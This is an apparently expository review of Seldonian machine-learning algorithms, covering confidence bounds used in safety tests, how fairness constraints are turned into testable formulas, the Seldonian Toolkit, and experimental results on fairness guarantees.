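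The distinction is easy to lose in practice. Chittepu and colleagues, whose algorithm trains language models within a limit on harmfulness, use Student's t in their safety test. They state that the bound is exact only under normality and call it a reasonable approximation for large samples. But in their abstract they describe "a proof that it will not return an unsafe solution" more often than the user allows, without mentioning the normality condition. This version of the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 definition. Their harmfulness scores vary between responses, so a standard deviation of zero is unlikely, but the bound could still be too low if the sample misses a few very harmful responses. They show in an appendix how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which would require a known range for the scores.

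### A tight bound with a recent proof

The t-test is hard to justify for yes/no outcomes because the exact bound is available. Many constraints concern other quantities, such as prediction errors or the cost of an accident. For these, practitioners used to have to choose between a loose bound that was proven to hold and a tighter one that had no proof.

Phan and colleagues aimed at this gap, especially for small samples. Their starting point is a picture of what the data leave unknown. Sort the observations from smallest to largest and add the top of the range, here 1, at the end:

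Z₍₁₎ ≤ Z₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ Z₍ₘ₎ ≤ Z₍ₘ₊₁₎ = 1.

Nobody knows how much of the population lies between one observation and the next. For a continuous distribution, however, these m + 1 shares behave like the pieces of a stick broken at m random points. Call the lengths of the pieces W₁, …, Wₘ₊₁. If each share of the population sat at the top of its gap, the mean would be

M = W₁Z₍₁₎ + W₂Z₍₂₎ + … + Wₘ₊₁Z₍ₘ₊₁₎,

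and the true mean cannot be higher than this for the actual shares. Breaking the stick many times on a computer gives a distribution of values for M, and its 95th percentile looks like a natural upper bound.

This recipe is equivalent to one that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, rediscovered it and found it competitive with Student's t without assuming normality, but they could only conjecture that it was valid. The stick-breaking picture suggests the bound but doesn't prove it, because the actual shares and observations come from the same draw, whereas the recipe holds the observations fixed and breaks the stick again.

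Phan and colleagues proved that a more cautious version of the bound is valid for every distribution with a known upper limit. They choose a rule for ranking samples from low to high. For each broken stick, they take the largest M over all samples ranked no higher than the one observed, and the bound is the 95th percentile of these maxima. With a suitable ranking, it is never looser than T. W. Anderson's 1969 bound, which is never looser than Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels. If the user specifies that the only possible values are 0 and 1, it gives the exact binomial bound, so 10 violations in 1,000 again yield 1.69%. However, it can never be tighter than Gaffke's bound, because the observed sample is always one of those included in the maximum.

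In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved the conjecture in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, showing that Gaffke's test is valid for independent, nonnegative observations, whatever their distributions. Thomas is Philip Thomas, the Seldonian framework's lead author. A safety test can now use Gaffke's bound and still be Seldonian in the strict sense.

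Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) then showed, in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, that the bound equals the exact binomial bound on yes/no data, so it would match that row of the table in every column. As the sample grows, the width of the corresponding two-sided interval approaches that of the normal approximation, so the t-test has no real advantage in large samples. In their simulations with 1,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 95% interval had an average width of 0.0367, compared with 0.0358 for the normal approximation with a known variance and 0.0859 for Hoeffding's inequality.

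Ming and colleagues also compared Gaffke's interval with four others, including two based on betting. Gaffke's was the shortest for all five distributions they tried, though each result averages only five repetitions. Another method, which matches Gaffke's width in very large samples, gave intervals 1.2 to 4.4 times as wide as Gaffke's at the sample sizes they tested, partly because they ran it on a coarse numerical grid.

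Ming and colleagues constructed another valid interval that is never longer than Gaffke's and sometimes shorter, but they found the improvement too small to matter in typical applications. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) showed that Gaffke's bound is the best of the valid lower bounds that rank the possible samples in the same order, so any improvement has to come from ranking them differently.

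Gaffke's bound takes more computation than a formula. Ming and colleagues calculate it with a numerical routine based on splines and suggest simulating the random weights when the sample is very large. A Seldonian algorithm needs to compute the bound only once per constraint, in the safety test. Candidate selection, which evaluates many models, can use a faster approximation such as the t formula.

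### Matching the bound to the outcome

For a yes/no harm, the exact binomial bound is the natural choice. It is standard, easy to compute, and valid however rare the harm is. A betting bound is better if the user wants to monitor the results as they arrive. Otherwise there is little reason to use another bound, because both of the newer bounds reduce to the exact binomial bound when the data are zeros and ones.

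For other quantities with a known range, the Seldonian algorithms described so far use Hoeffding's inequality when they need a strict guarantee and Student's t when they need to return models from a realistic amount of data. Statisticians who work on bounded means have moved on to betting and, since the proof, to Gaffke's bound. Gaffke's is the better default when the user fixes the sample size beforehand and the records are independent. Betting also remains valid under some dependence, as long as the expected value of each record, given the earlier ones, stays the same.

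Heavy-tailed quantities are harder to bound because a few extreme values can account for much of the average, so the argument about rare harms applies to them with more force. Suppose that an accident can cost up to $10 million and that 1,000 safety records show no cost at all. Any valid 95% upper bound on the average cost must then be at least 0.2991% of the maximum, or about $30,000 per case. With no maximum, the data alone cannot give a valid finite upper bound. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence* (2025) states that for unbounded data, the user must already know an upper bound on some moment, such as the variance. Student's t gives a bound without this knowledge, but that bound can be far too low when the sample is skewed.

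A user can cap the costs at some level and use Gaffke's bound on the capped values, but the guarantee then covers only the capped cost. This makes it unsuitable when the accidents that matter most have costs above the cap.

The problem is much milder when the user wants to show that a benefit is large enough. Ignoring rare, enormous values can only make the average benefit look smaller, so a lower confidence bound requires a known minimum but not a known maximum. This helps with importance-weighted estimates of a decision policy's return, which can have a very long upper tail. Guaranteeing validity still reduces the test's power when the data are skewed. Ming and colleagues simulated samples of 100 from an exponential distribution whose mean was 20% above the threshold. Gaffke's test, with δ = 0.05, detected the difference 51% of the time, compared with 29% for a test from their earlier paper.

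## How is a user's definition of bad behavior turned into something testable?

The bounds in the last section apply to the average of one number per record, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and the user has to supply that number. A doctor who can't write a formula for harm may still recognize it when it happens. UMass Amherst therefore describes an interface in which the user labels outcomes as undesirable or not. In the diabetes application, the undesirable outcomes are those that include dangerously low blood sugar. Labeling is simplest in reinforcement learning, where the user labels only what occurred in the training data. For a classifier, the user may have to judge every prediction it could make for each record. A regression model can predict infinitely many values, so the user has to write a rule that labels them.

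Other definitions of bad behavior compare several averages. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will reoffend, and the user wants its false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders it labels high-risk) to be similar for men and women. No estimate of the size of the gap between the two rates is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples. Even if the true rates are equal, the observed rates will differ by chance, so the observed gap is too large on average.

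Stephen Giguere, who co-wrote the 2019 *Science* paper, proposed an interface in which the designer programs a set of "base variables", such as the false positive rate for men, and the user types an equation for g that combines them. Only the base variables need unbiased estimates. Thomas and colleagues used this interface in their classification algorithm. Its users can combine common statistics using constants and operators such as addition, division and absolute value, and they can add any statistic for which they have an unbiased estimate.

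### From a formula to a bound

If the user tolerates a gap of up to 10 percentage points, the equation is

g = |FPR(men) − FPR(women)| − 0.1.

The software parses this into a tree. The two rates are at the bottom, followed by the subtraction, the absolute value and, at the top, the subtraction of 0.1. The safety test computes a confidence interval for each rate and works its way up, applying each operation to intervals instead of numbers. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, the rules are:

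| Operation | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | a + c | b + d |
| x − y | a − d | b − c |
| x × y | Smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd | Largest of ac, ad, bc, bd |
| 1 / y, if the interval for y excludes 0 | 1/d | 1/c |
| \|x\| | 0 if the interval for x contains 0, otherwise the smaller of \|a\| and \|b\| | The larger of \|a\| and \|b\| |

To divide x by y, the software multiplies x by 1/y. If the intervals at the bottom of the expression tree contain the true rates, the interval at the top also contains the true value of g. The model passes if the upper end of that top interval is at or below zero.

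This argument requires all the intervals at the bottom to hold together. Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ if the software divides δ among them. In the example there are two rates, and each needs a lower and an upper bound. With δ = 0.05, each of the four bounds gets 0.0125. For 2,000 relevant cases per group, Hoeffding's margin is

√( ln(1/0.0125) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

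For 1,000 cases it is 4.7 points. The relevant cases are the people in the safety data who did not reoffend, since nobody else counts toward a false positive rate. Suppose that the tool labels 12% of these men and 10% of these women high-risk:

| Quantity (percentage points) | 2,000 cases per group | 1,000 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | 8.7 to 15.3 | 7.3 to 16.7 |
| Women's rate | 6.7 to 13.3 | 5.3 to 14.7 |
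| Men's rate − women's rate | −4.6 to 8.6 | −7.4 to 11.4 |
| Absolute value | 0 to 8.6 | 0 to 11.4 |
| g, after subtracting 10 | −10 to −1.4 | −10 to 1.4 |
| Output | The model | NSF |

The observed gap is 2 points in both columns, but only the larger sample is enough to show that the true gap is below 10.

### Where the bound becomes loose

Interval arithmetic allows for the possibility that the men's rate is at the top of its interval while the women's is at the bottom. Independent errors rarely combine so badly. Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to the difference between the averages of m₁ men and m₂ women, with margin

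√( (1/m₁ + 1/m₂) ln(1/δ′) / 2 ),

where δ′ is the error probability for one direction. With 1,000 cases per group and δ′ = δ/2, the margin is 6.1 points. The gap is then at most 8.1 points, and the model that failed in the table passes.

Even this is more conservative than necessary. The true difference is either positive or negative, and the test can understate the gap only if the bound in that direction fails. Each direction can therefore use the full δ, which lowers the bound on the gap to 7.5 points.

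The Seldonian Toolkit has a ready-made base variable for a difference, *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.MEDCustomBaseNode*. Like NDLR, it bounds the average difference between paired prediction errors, so it leaves part of the larger group unused when the groups differ in size. It also works poorly with the basic form of Hoeffding's inequality because paired differences have a wider range. In the example, they can be anything from −1 to 1, which gives a bound of 10.6 points with δ/2 per direction, so the model fails again. Student's t avoids this problem because it uses the actual spread of the differences.

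Bounds also become loose when a quantity appears twice in an expression. Suppose two error rates, A and B, are each known to lie between 20% and 30%, and the user wants to limit A's share of their sum, A/(A + B). Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of A as if they could have different values, which gives a range of 33% to 75%. Rewriting the share as 1/(1 + B/A), in which A appears once, narrows the range to between 40% and 60%. The software assigns a repeated base variable only one share of δ, but this does not prevent the widening.

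Ratios are hard to bound when the denominator may be close to zero. With 2,000 cases per group and observed rates of 2% and 1%, both Hoeffding intervals extend below zero, so the ratio has no finite bound. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*, an undefined upper bound is treated as infinite, so the model fails the safety test.

Multiplying out removes the division. "The women's rate is at least 80% of the men's" means the same as

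0.8 × (men's rate) − (women's rate) ≤ 0,

and the test can bound this weighted difference directly. Suppose that an employer's model selects 40% of 1,000 men and 38% of 1,000 women. Interval arithmetic shows only that the women's rate is at least 75% of the men's. The direct bound is enough to certify 80%.

Formulas with many base variables give looser bounds, mainly because the margins add up. One constraint in Seldonian ML requires the gap in false negative rates plus the gap in false positive rates to be at most 35 percentage points. It needs an upper and a lower bound on each of four rates, and each of these eight bounds has error probability δ/8. With 2,000 relevant cases for each rate, the four margins total about 14 points, or two-fifths of the limit. Dividing δ by eight instead of four adds only one of those points, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the logarithm of δ.

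For the same reason, dividing δ unevenly helps little. The Toolkit divides it equally by default, but users can set the shares themselves. With 10,000 men and 1,000 women, giving the women's rate 90% of δ reduces the combined margin only from 6.2 to 6.1 points. The software also computes only the bounds it needs. For example, a limit on a single false positive rate requires only an upper bound, so no part of δ has to go to a lower one.

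### What a formula cannot capture

Every base variable needs a valid confidence interval, which usually comes from an unbiased estimate but doesn't have to. Suppose a user wants to compare a policy with the best average outcome that any available policy could achieve. That maximum has no obvious unbiased estimate, because the policy that looks best on a sample does so partly by chance. The designer can instead compute an upper bound for each policy, each with error probability δ, and take the largest. The result is too low only if the bound for the truly best policy is too low, so the error probability stays at δ however many policies there are.

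A guarantee that nobody suffers more than a certain amount of harm is harder to test. Even if 1,000 records all fall below that level, about 0.3% of the population could still exceed it. The records do not show how much harm those people would suffer, and no finite sample can rule them out. The user can constrain the share of people above a level, but constraining the maximum requires knowledge from outside the data.

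A constraint also can't cover a harm that nobody records. If courts detain the defendants whom the tool labels high-risk, nobody learns which of them would not have committed a crime if released, so these false positives never enter the data. If the records show arrests instead of crimes, the constraint limits errors in predicting arrests. In both cases, the confidence interval may be valid, but for a different quantity from the one the user meant to constrain.

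Some harms would be visible in the data but are hard to write as an equation. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing robot breaking a child's finger, which most users could not define mathematically. Labeling can help with such harms once they have occurred. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behavior that the user never considered.

### Differences and ratios

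A user who wants two groups to have similar error rates must decide whether to limit the difference between the rates or their ratio. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this choice can matter, using false positive rates of 2% and 1%. The difference is one percentage point, which seems small, but members of the first group are twice as likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk.

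For two rates M₀ and M₁, Yeh and colleagues define

ε_d = |M₁ − M₀| and ε_r = 1 − (smaller rate / larger rate),

so that 0 means equality on both measures. It follows that

ε_r = ε_d / max(M₀, M₁).

Since rates are at most 1, ε_r is never smaller than ε_d. Limiting ε_r to 0.2 therefore also limits ε_d to 0.2, but limiting ε_d doesn't usefully limit ε_r when the rates can be close to zero. For example, if both rates lie between 1% and 10%, a difference of 5 percentage points puts ε_r between 0.50 and 0.83. If both lie between 85% and 94%, the same difference puts ε_r between 0.053 and 0.056, so it hardly matters which of the two is limited.

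Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models and tested them on two data sets: COMPAS, which contains criminal records, and LIAR, which contains statements labeled true or false. When the models could not use race or party affiliation as an input, the differences in false positive and false negative rates were usually small, but ε_r still ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference may therefore exclude very few models. Nobody would deploy a random model, so they also trained models with the Seldonian Toolkit, with 1,000 runs at each of six tolerances. On COMPAS, the ratios varied widely among models trained with a limit on the difference in false negative rates.

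They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. Habit seems to explain much of the current practice. When they asked five sets of authors who had trained models with the difference, all five said they had chosen it because earlier papers did.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also favors ratios, because a difference ignores how common the harm already is and many regulatory standards are written as ratios. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) advises against them because it found them easy to misread, being very sensitive to imbalances in group size and in the share of positive outcomes. The two positions partly reflect the same property, that a ratio reacts strongly when rates are low. This is useful if doubling a small risk is a serious wrong, but misleading if the doubling is mostly noise.

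Another drawback of ratios is that they depend on which outcome the user counts. False positive rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.5, while the corresponding rates of correct labels, 98% and 99%, have a ratio of 0.99. The difference is one percentage point in both cases. A user who chooses the ratio should therefore apply it to the rate of the harmful outcome.

Yeh and colleagues leave open whether limiting a ratio needs more data than limiting a difference. The bounds above suggest that the strictness of the limit matters more than which of the two it uses. If both groups have an observed false positive rate of 2%, requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 allows a gap of only 0.4 percentage points. Certifying that ratio takes about 190,000 relevant cases per group with the direct Hoeffding bound, or roughly 8,000 with Student's t. Limiting the difference to 10 percentage points takes about 370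 with Hoeffding's bound, but limiting it to 0.4 points would take as many as the ratio.

The ratio of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, and the Toolkit calls the corresponding constraint "disparate impact". The legal doctrine of the same name is different, as Watkins and Chen (2024) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. They criticize popular fairness software for building in the rule without the legal nuances. Meeting this numerical limit does not determine whether using a model is lawful.

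### The Seldonian Toolkit's constraint language

In the Toolkit, the user writes g as a line of text. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* lists what the line may contain: the four arithmetic operators, the functions min, max, abs and exp, constants, and named statistics such as FPR for the false positive rate. A vertical bar restricts a statistic to a group, and more than one attribute can follow it. For example:

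- `0.88 <= TPR` requires a true positive rate of at least 88%.
- `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2` limits the false positive rate to 20% among women of one racial group.
- `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15` limits the gap between the shares of men and women who receive a positive prediction to 15 points.
- `J_pi_new >= 0.5` requires a new policy in reinforcement learning to have an average return of at least 0.5.

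The software moves all the terms to one side to get an expression that should be at or below zero. The user sets a separate δ for each constraint. Programmers can add their own statistics. They can also add base variables with their own method of computing an interval, which is how a user would implement the direct bounds described above. People who do not program can use a graphical interface with five predefined fairness constraints and blocks that they can drag into new ones. The interface helps only with writing constraints, but according to the Seldonian Toolkit's home page, future releases will let users train and evaluate models without programming.

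It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the Toolkit. The first alpha version came out in September 2022, and the Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog* lists many later additions, including support for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, but does not date them. The package listing *Core library for Seldonian algorithms* showed version 0.8.11 in January 2024. The documentation is also out of date, since the home page still lists random forests as unsupported although the changelog records their addition.

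According to the changelog, earlier versions of the software used the wrong number of records to calculate confidence intervals in some edge cases. The proof of the safety guarantee assumes the software computes the bound correctly, so anyone relying on a model certified by an early version should rerun the safety test with the corrected code.

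## How well have fairness guarantees held in practice?

Experiments with Seldonian algorithms report three measures. Accuracy is how well the returned models predict. The solution rate is the share of training runs that return a model, and the failure rate is the share that return one that violates the fairness constraints. The guarantee limits only the failure rate. An algorithm can keep that rate at zero by always returning "No Solution Found" (NSF), so a low failure rate has to be read alongside the other two measures. Measuring the failure rate takes many runs on different training sets and enough extra data to judge each returned model.

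### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested QNDLR, the version of their regression algorithm that uses Student's t, on the records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. The algorithm used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. As in the résumé example, the constraint limited the gap between two groups' average prediction errors. The groups were women and men, the limit was 0.05 grade points, and δ was 5%.

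| Method | Women's average error minus men's |
|---|---|
| Least-squares linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty on the gap, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty on the gap, weight 1.0 | −0.04 |
| QNDLR | 0.03 |

A negative number means that the method underrated women relative to men. The three standard methods far exceeded the limit, even though their inputs did not include gender. QNDLR stayed within the limit, but its mean squared error was slightly higher. It did not make the predictions more accurate for everyone, although Thomas and colleagues say that people often misread their results that way.

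QNDLR returned an acceptable line in every run, but the runs do not measure how often it would do so on new data sets. The experiment used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on every student but one, predicts the grade of the student left out, and repeats this for all 43,303 students. Any two of the training sets differ by a single student, so the experiment comes close to repeating one training run 43,303 times.

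The same problem affects a claim about the penalized regression. With a weight of 1.0, it also met the limit, but Thomas and colleagues infer from the error bars that it would break the limit more than 5% of the time. They cannot establish that from nearly identical training sets. Their better argument is that a user would not have known beforehand to choose 1.0 over 0.1.

The tests on synthetic job applicants used a tolerance of 0.1 and 200 runs at each training set size. NDLR, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, never returned an unacceptable regression line. QNDLR's failure rate stayed below 5%.

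### Five definitions of fairness

The classification experiments used the same student records and come closer to a real test of the failure rate. The task was to predict whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0, again without using gender as an input. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with five constraints, each with δ = 5%:

| Definition | What it compares between women and men | Limit |
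|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | Tolerance of 0.35 |

The researchers ran 250 trials for each training set size. In each trial, they trained a classifier on a randomly drawn set of students and evaluated it on a larger set from the remaining records. They compared a Seldonian classifier and a quasi-Seldonian one with five ordinary linear methods and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn accepts limits on statistics such as error rates within groups. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between gender and the classifier's output,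 as a proxy for disparate impact. The researchers ran both with several tolerance settings.

The failure rates of both Seldonian algorithms stayed below 5% for all five definitions and every training set size. The ordinary methods typically returned classifiers that violated the constraints, however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each met the limits in some settings and violated them in others. Thomas and colleagues point out that, on small training sets, Fairness Constraints often violated disparate impact and Fairlearn often violated demographic parity, even though each method was built for that definition.

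Other parts of the comparison are less informative because they test methods against limits the methods were not set to enforce. Fairness Constraints was never meant to control false positive rates. The Fairlearn code could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so the comparison used equalized odds in place of the other three definitions. Violations in these cases show that the fairness definitions differ, which was already known.

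On small training sets, the Seldonian algorithms often returned No Solution Found (NSF), while Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints always returned a classifier. Much of the difference in failure rates therefore comes from the safety test and not from a better way of training classifiers. Thomas and colleagues suggest building Fairlearn into a Seldonian algorithm that rejects Fairlearn's unfair results. The Seldonian algorithms had low solution rates, and in some cases low accuracy, until they had enough data. Their accuracy was then comparable to that of the best alternatives.

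### Learning from logged decisions

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm makes one decision per person and receives feedback only on the action taken, whereas a classifier's training data include the correct label for every person. Tutoring software that gives a student one of several lessons, for example, can record how the student scored after that lesson, but not how the student would have scored after another. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) extended the Seldonian design to these problems with an algorithm called RobinHood. "Offline" means that it learns from a log of past decisions without trying out new ones.

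Estimating g is difficult for a policy that nobody has used. RobinHood multiplies each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. The reweighted outcomes have the same expected value as outcomes under the new policy, so RobinHood can compute confidence intervals from them and combine the intervals into a bound on g, as in the previous section. Some constraints are easier to estimate because they don't depend on outcomes. For example, the applicants' records and the new policy are enough to estimate the share of each group that the policy would approve for a loan.

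Metevier and colleagues tested the bandit algorithm RobinHood in three settings. For a tutoring system, they ran a user study and wrote their own fairness definitions, based on the expected scores of male and female students. For loan approval, they applied well-known fairness definitions to the Statlog German credit data set. The third setting used criminal records released by the news organization ProPublica, with a constraint on how often the policy took the same action for defendants of different races. They report that RobinHood produced fair policies in all three settings and performed competitively with other bandit algorithms. The guarantee in the tutoring experiment was only approximate because the confidence intervals were computed with the bootstrap.

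In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one reviewer noted that the competing algorithms' failure rates approached RobinHood's as the training sets grew, and asked why. This is probably because policies are less likely to look acceptable by chance when there is more data. An algorithm without a safety test will then rarely fail, provided that the policy it chooses is well within the limit. If so, the test matters most when data are scarce or when improving performance tends to violate the constraint.

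Another reviewer objected to the word "fair", arguing that RobinHood ensures that a model has certain statistical properties, which is valuable, but that whether a decision is fair also depends on how people built the model and where they use it. The tutoring constraints, for example, compared each gender's expected score under the new policy with that gender's average in the log. If the old software had served women badly, a policy that served them equally badly could still pass. The objection does not affect the proof, which does not depend on what g is called, but it does apply to the claim that the algorithm returns "fair solutions" and to the grade experiments.

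A third reviewer asked why the algorithm should ever return NSF, when choosing actions at random would treat everyone alike. A policy that ignores who the person is does exactly satisfy a constraint on how often each group receives an action, as does a classifier that gives everybody the same label, and no data are needed to know this. A designer could therefore raise the solution rate to 100% for such constraints by returning a useless model instead of NSF, so readers need to consider accuracy alongside the solution rate. Random choice can violate the tutoring constraints, because random lessons might lower both groups' scores.

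The reviewer also wanted a comparison with a simpler method that adds the constraint to the training objective with an adjustable penalty. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method. In its example, a pharmacy chooses when to remind patients to collect prescriptions. Women in the data respond more often than men, and a policy that simply maximizes overall response widens the gap. The method raises the penalty while the gap is above the user's threshold and lowers it otherwise.

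Guo and colleagues criticize RobinHood for searching for a candidate by black-box optimization, which tries out policies and compares their scores without using gradients, and so scales poorly to large data sets with many variables. This is true of RobinHood but not of Seldonian algorithms in general, since a designer can replace the search with gradient descent without affecting the guarantee. They also argue that requiring a high-probability guarantee may make the results too conservative and sacrifice too much reward. The loss of reward is real, but their own method avoids it by giving up the guarantee. They prove that training converges, but they don't limit how often the resulting policy exceeds the threshold.

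### Delayed effects of decisions

A classifier can satisfy every definition in the table above and still leave people worse off later. Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that lending rules that look fair when a bank applies them can harm the group they are supposed to protect, for example through loans that people then fail to repay. Their analysis assumed a known formula for how decisions affect people's finances. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replaced the formula with data. Their algorithm, ELF, needs a log of each person's features, the existing classifier's prediction, and a later measure of how the person fared, such as their savings rate two years after a loan decision.

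ELF certifies a constraint of the form

g(θ) = τ − E[ I | group ],

where I is the later outcome when classifier θ makes the predictions and τ is the lowest acceptable average. The user can set τ to the average outcome in the log, so that the new classifier must do at least as well for the group as the old one did. Like RobinHood, ELF reweights the logged outcomes to estimate what would happen under the new classifier. It assumes that a given prediction has the same effect on a given person whichever classifier made it. If τ comes from the log, it also has a sampling error of its own, which the test ignores when it treats τ as a fixed number.

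Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether a person would have a full-time job, and separate constraints with δ = 10% protected Black and white youth. The people were real, but the delayed impact was not. It came from a formula:

I = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise,

where the noise had a different average for each race, and α set how much the prediction mattered. The main results use α = 0.9 and 500 trials for each amount of data.

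ELF never returned a classifier that violated either constraint. With fewer than 1,000 training records it returned no classifier, and with 4,096 it returned one in 91% of trials. At 1,000 records its classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the competing methods, and the difference shrank as the data grew. The experiment also required an accuracy of at least 75%. When α was close to zero, the effect of the predictions was hard to distinguish from the noise, so ELF needed more data and its accuracy fell from about 90% to as low as 84% in some settings.

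The competing methods were logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, and the quasi-Seldonian classifier with the usual fairness definitions. All of them violated the constraint for Black youth whenever they returned a classifier, and many also violated the one for white youth. The noise has the same average under any classifier, so the average impact for a group can change only through the share of its members whom the classifier predicts will find work. Apart from the sampling error in τ, "no worse than the old classifier" therefore meant predicting employment at least as often as the old classifier did. The competing methods failed because none of them was given this requirement, including the quasi-Seldonian classifier, whose guarantee covered different constraints.

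The experiment is stronger evidence about ELF itself. In all 500 trials at each size, ELF met a requirement whose formula it was not given, using only logged outcomes. It has not yet been shown to work on measured real-world outcomes. Weber and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with such a test, which is that data on effects that take years to appear reflect conditions from years ago, while the guarantee assumes that nothing has changed since.

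They also prove that the solution rate approaches 100% as the amount of data grows indefinitely, provided that some classifier is strictly within the fairness limit. Their proof does not specify how much data a user needs. They credit Metevier and colleagues with a similar proof for RobinHood.

### Fair representations

So far each guarantee has covered one model for one task. Many organizations instead use data that somebody else has already processed into a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes each person, image or text. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, tried to certify the representation once, so that every model built on it would be fair. Let Δ(τ, φ) be the difference between two groups' shares of positive predictions when a model τ uses the representation φ. (This τ is a model, not ELF's threshold.) The constraint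 function is

g(φ) = sup Δ(τ, φ) − ε, over all possible models τ,

where "sup" means the largest value. The algorithm, called FRG, must therefore bound the unfairness of the worst model that anyone could build, including one designed to discriminate.

Nobody can test all possible models, so Luo and colleagues used a result from information theory. If a representation reveals little about which group a person belongs to, no model using it can treat the groups very differently. The amount revealed, called mutual information, is too hard to compute, so the safety test bounds a quantity known to be larger.

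Each of these steps is conservative, and combining them makes the method much more so. On Adult, a data set of census records used to predict income, the user allowed a gap of 0.2 between men and women with δ = 10%. The theory limits mutual information to about 0.0044 for that gap. FRG returned a representation in every run and kept its failure rate below 10%. But the gap in the income predictions was close to zero, far below the allowed 0.2, and the predictions were relatively poor.

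Luo and colleagues therefore loosened the threshold by adding an allowance for the slack in the theory. For a stricter gap limit of 0.08 on the same data, they let the bound on mutual information reach 0.32, more than 70 times the earlier threshold. This version predicted better than the other methods that stayed within the gap limit often enough. They acknowledge that it has no guarantee, because nobody knows how large the allowance can safely be.

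Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to recover the guarantee in a different way in a successor paper, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They train an adversary, a model that predicts each person's group from the representation, and the safety test bounds the gap Δ for the adversary's predictions. If the adversary is the worst possible model, the bound also covers all other models.

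The experiments used three data sets, six competing methods, δ = 10% and 20 training runs per setting. FRG's failure rate was at most 10% and its solution rate at least 90% on all three data sets. Most competitors failed more often, especially when the limit was strict or the task was to guess the group itself. Several met the limit on the validation data used to tune them but broke it on the test data. This supports the case for a separate test more directly than the earlier comparisons do, because these methods had been tuned to meet the limit they broke. One competitor, FARE, also kept its failure rate low. It computes its own certificate, but the user cannot choose the limit, and the certified gaps were often several times larger than desired.

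The weak point is the assumption that the adversary is the worst possible model. The 2023 version overstated the worst case, which reduced accuracy. An imperfect adversary understates the worst case, which can let an unfair representation pass. Luo and colleagues approximate the adversary by training a model to predict group membership, and report that this is sufficient in practice.

They prove that Δ equals the absolute covariance between the prediction and the group, divided by the variance of the group variable, so the worst model is the one that maximizes covariance, not accuracy. Suppose that 67% of people are men and that the population has two halves, the first 55% men and the second 79%. The representation reveals only which half a person belongs to. The most accurate way to guess a person's group is to guess "man" for everyone, which gives a gap of zero. A model that gives a positive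 prediction only to the second half selects 59% of men and 32% of women, a gap of 27 percentage points. An adversary trained and judged on accuracy would miss this gap.

### Outside confirmation

No outside group appears to have replicated these failure rates. Philip Thomas co-authored every Seldonian study described in this section, including the 2025 work on representations. Independent researchers have mostly compared other methods. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, tests four ways of training neural networks under fairness constraints against two baselines on US census data, and none of the six is Seldonian. The paper reports fairness scores averaged over ten runs, which cannot show how often a method breaks a limit that is supposed to hold 95% of the time.

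The number of runs also limits what the Seldonian experiments can establish by themselves. The last column below gives the exact binomial bound on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence, if an experiment saw no failures at all, treating its runs as independent:

| Experiment | δ | Runs per setting | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade classification | 5% | 250 | 1.2% |
| Delayed impact (ELF) | 10% | 500 | 0.6% |
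| Fair representations, 2023 | 10% | 10 | 25.9% |
| Fair representations, 2025 | 10% | 20 | 13.9% |

The experiments on representations have too few runs to confirm that the failure rate is at most 10%, even if none fail. Two failures in 20 runs, exactly the permitted share, would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. Confirmation matters most in these experiments, because the 2023 version that worked well has no proof and the 2025 version depends on the adversary.

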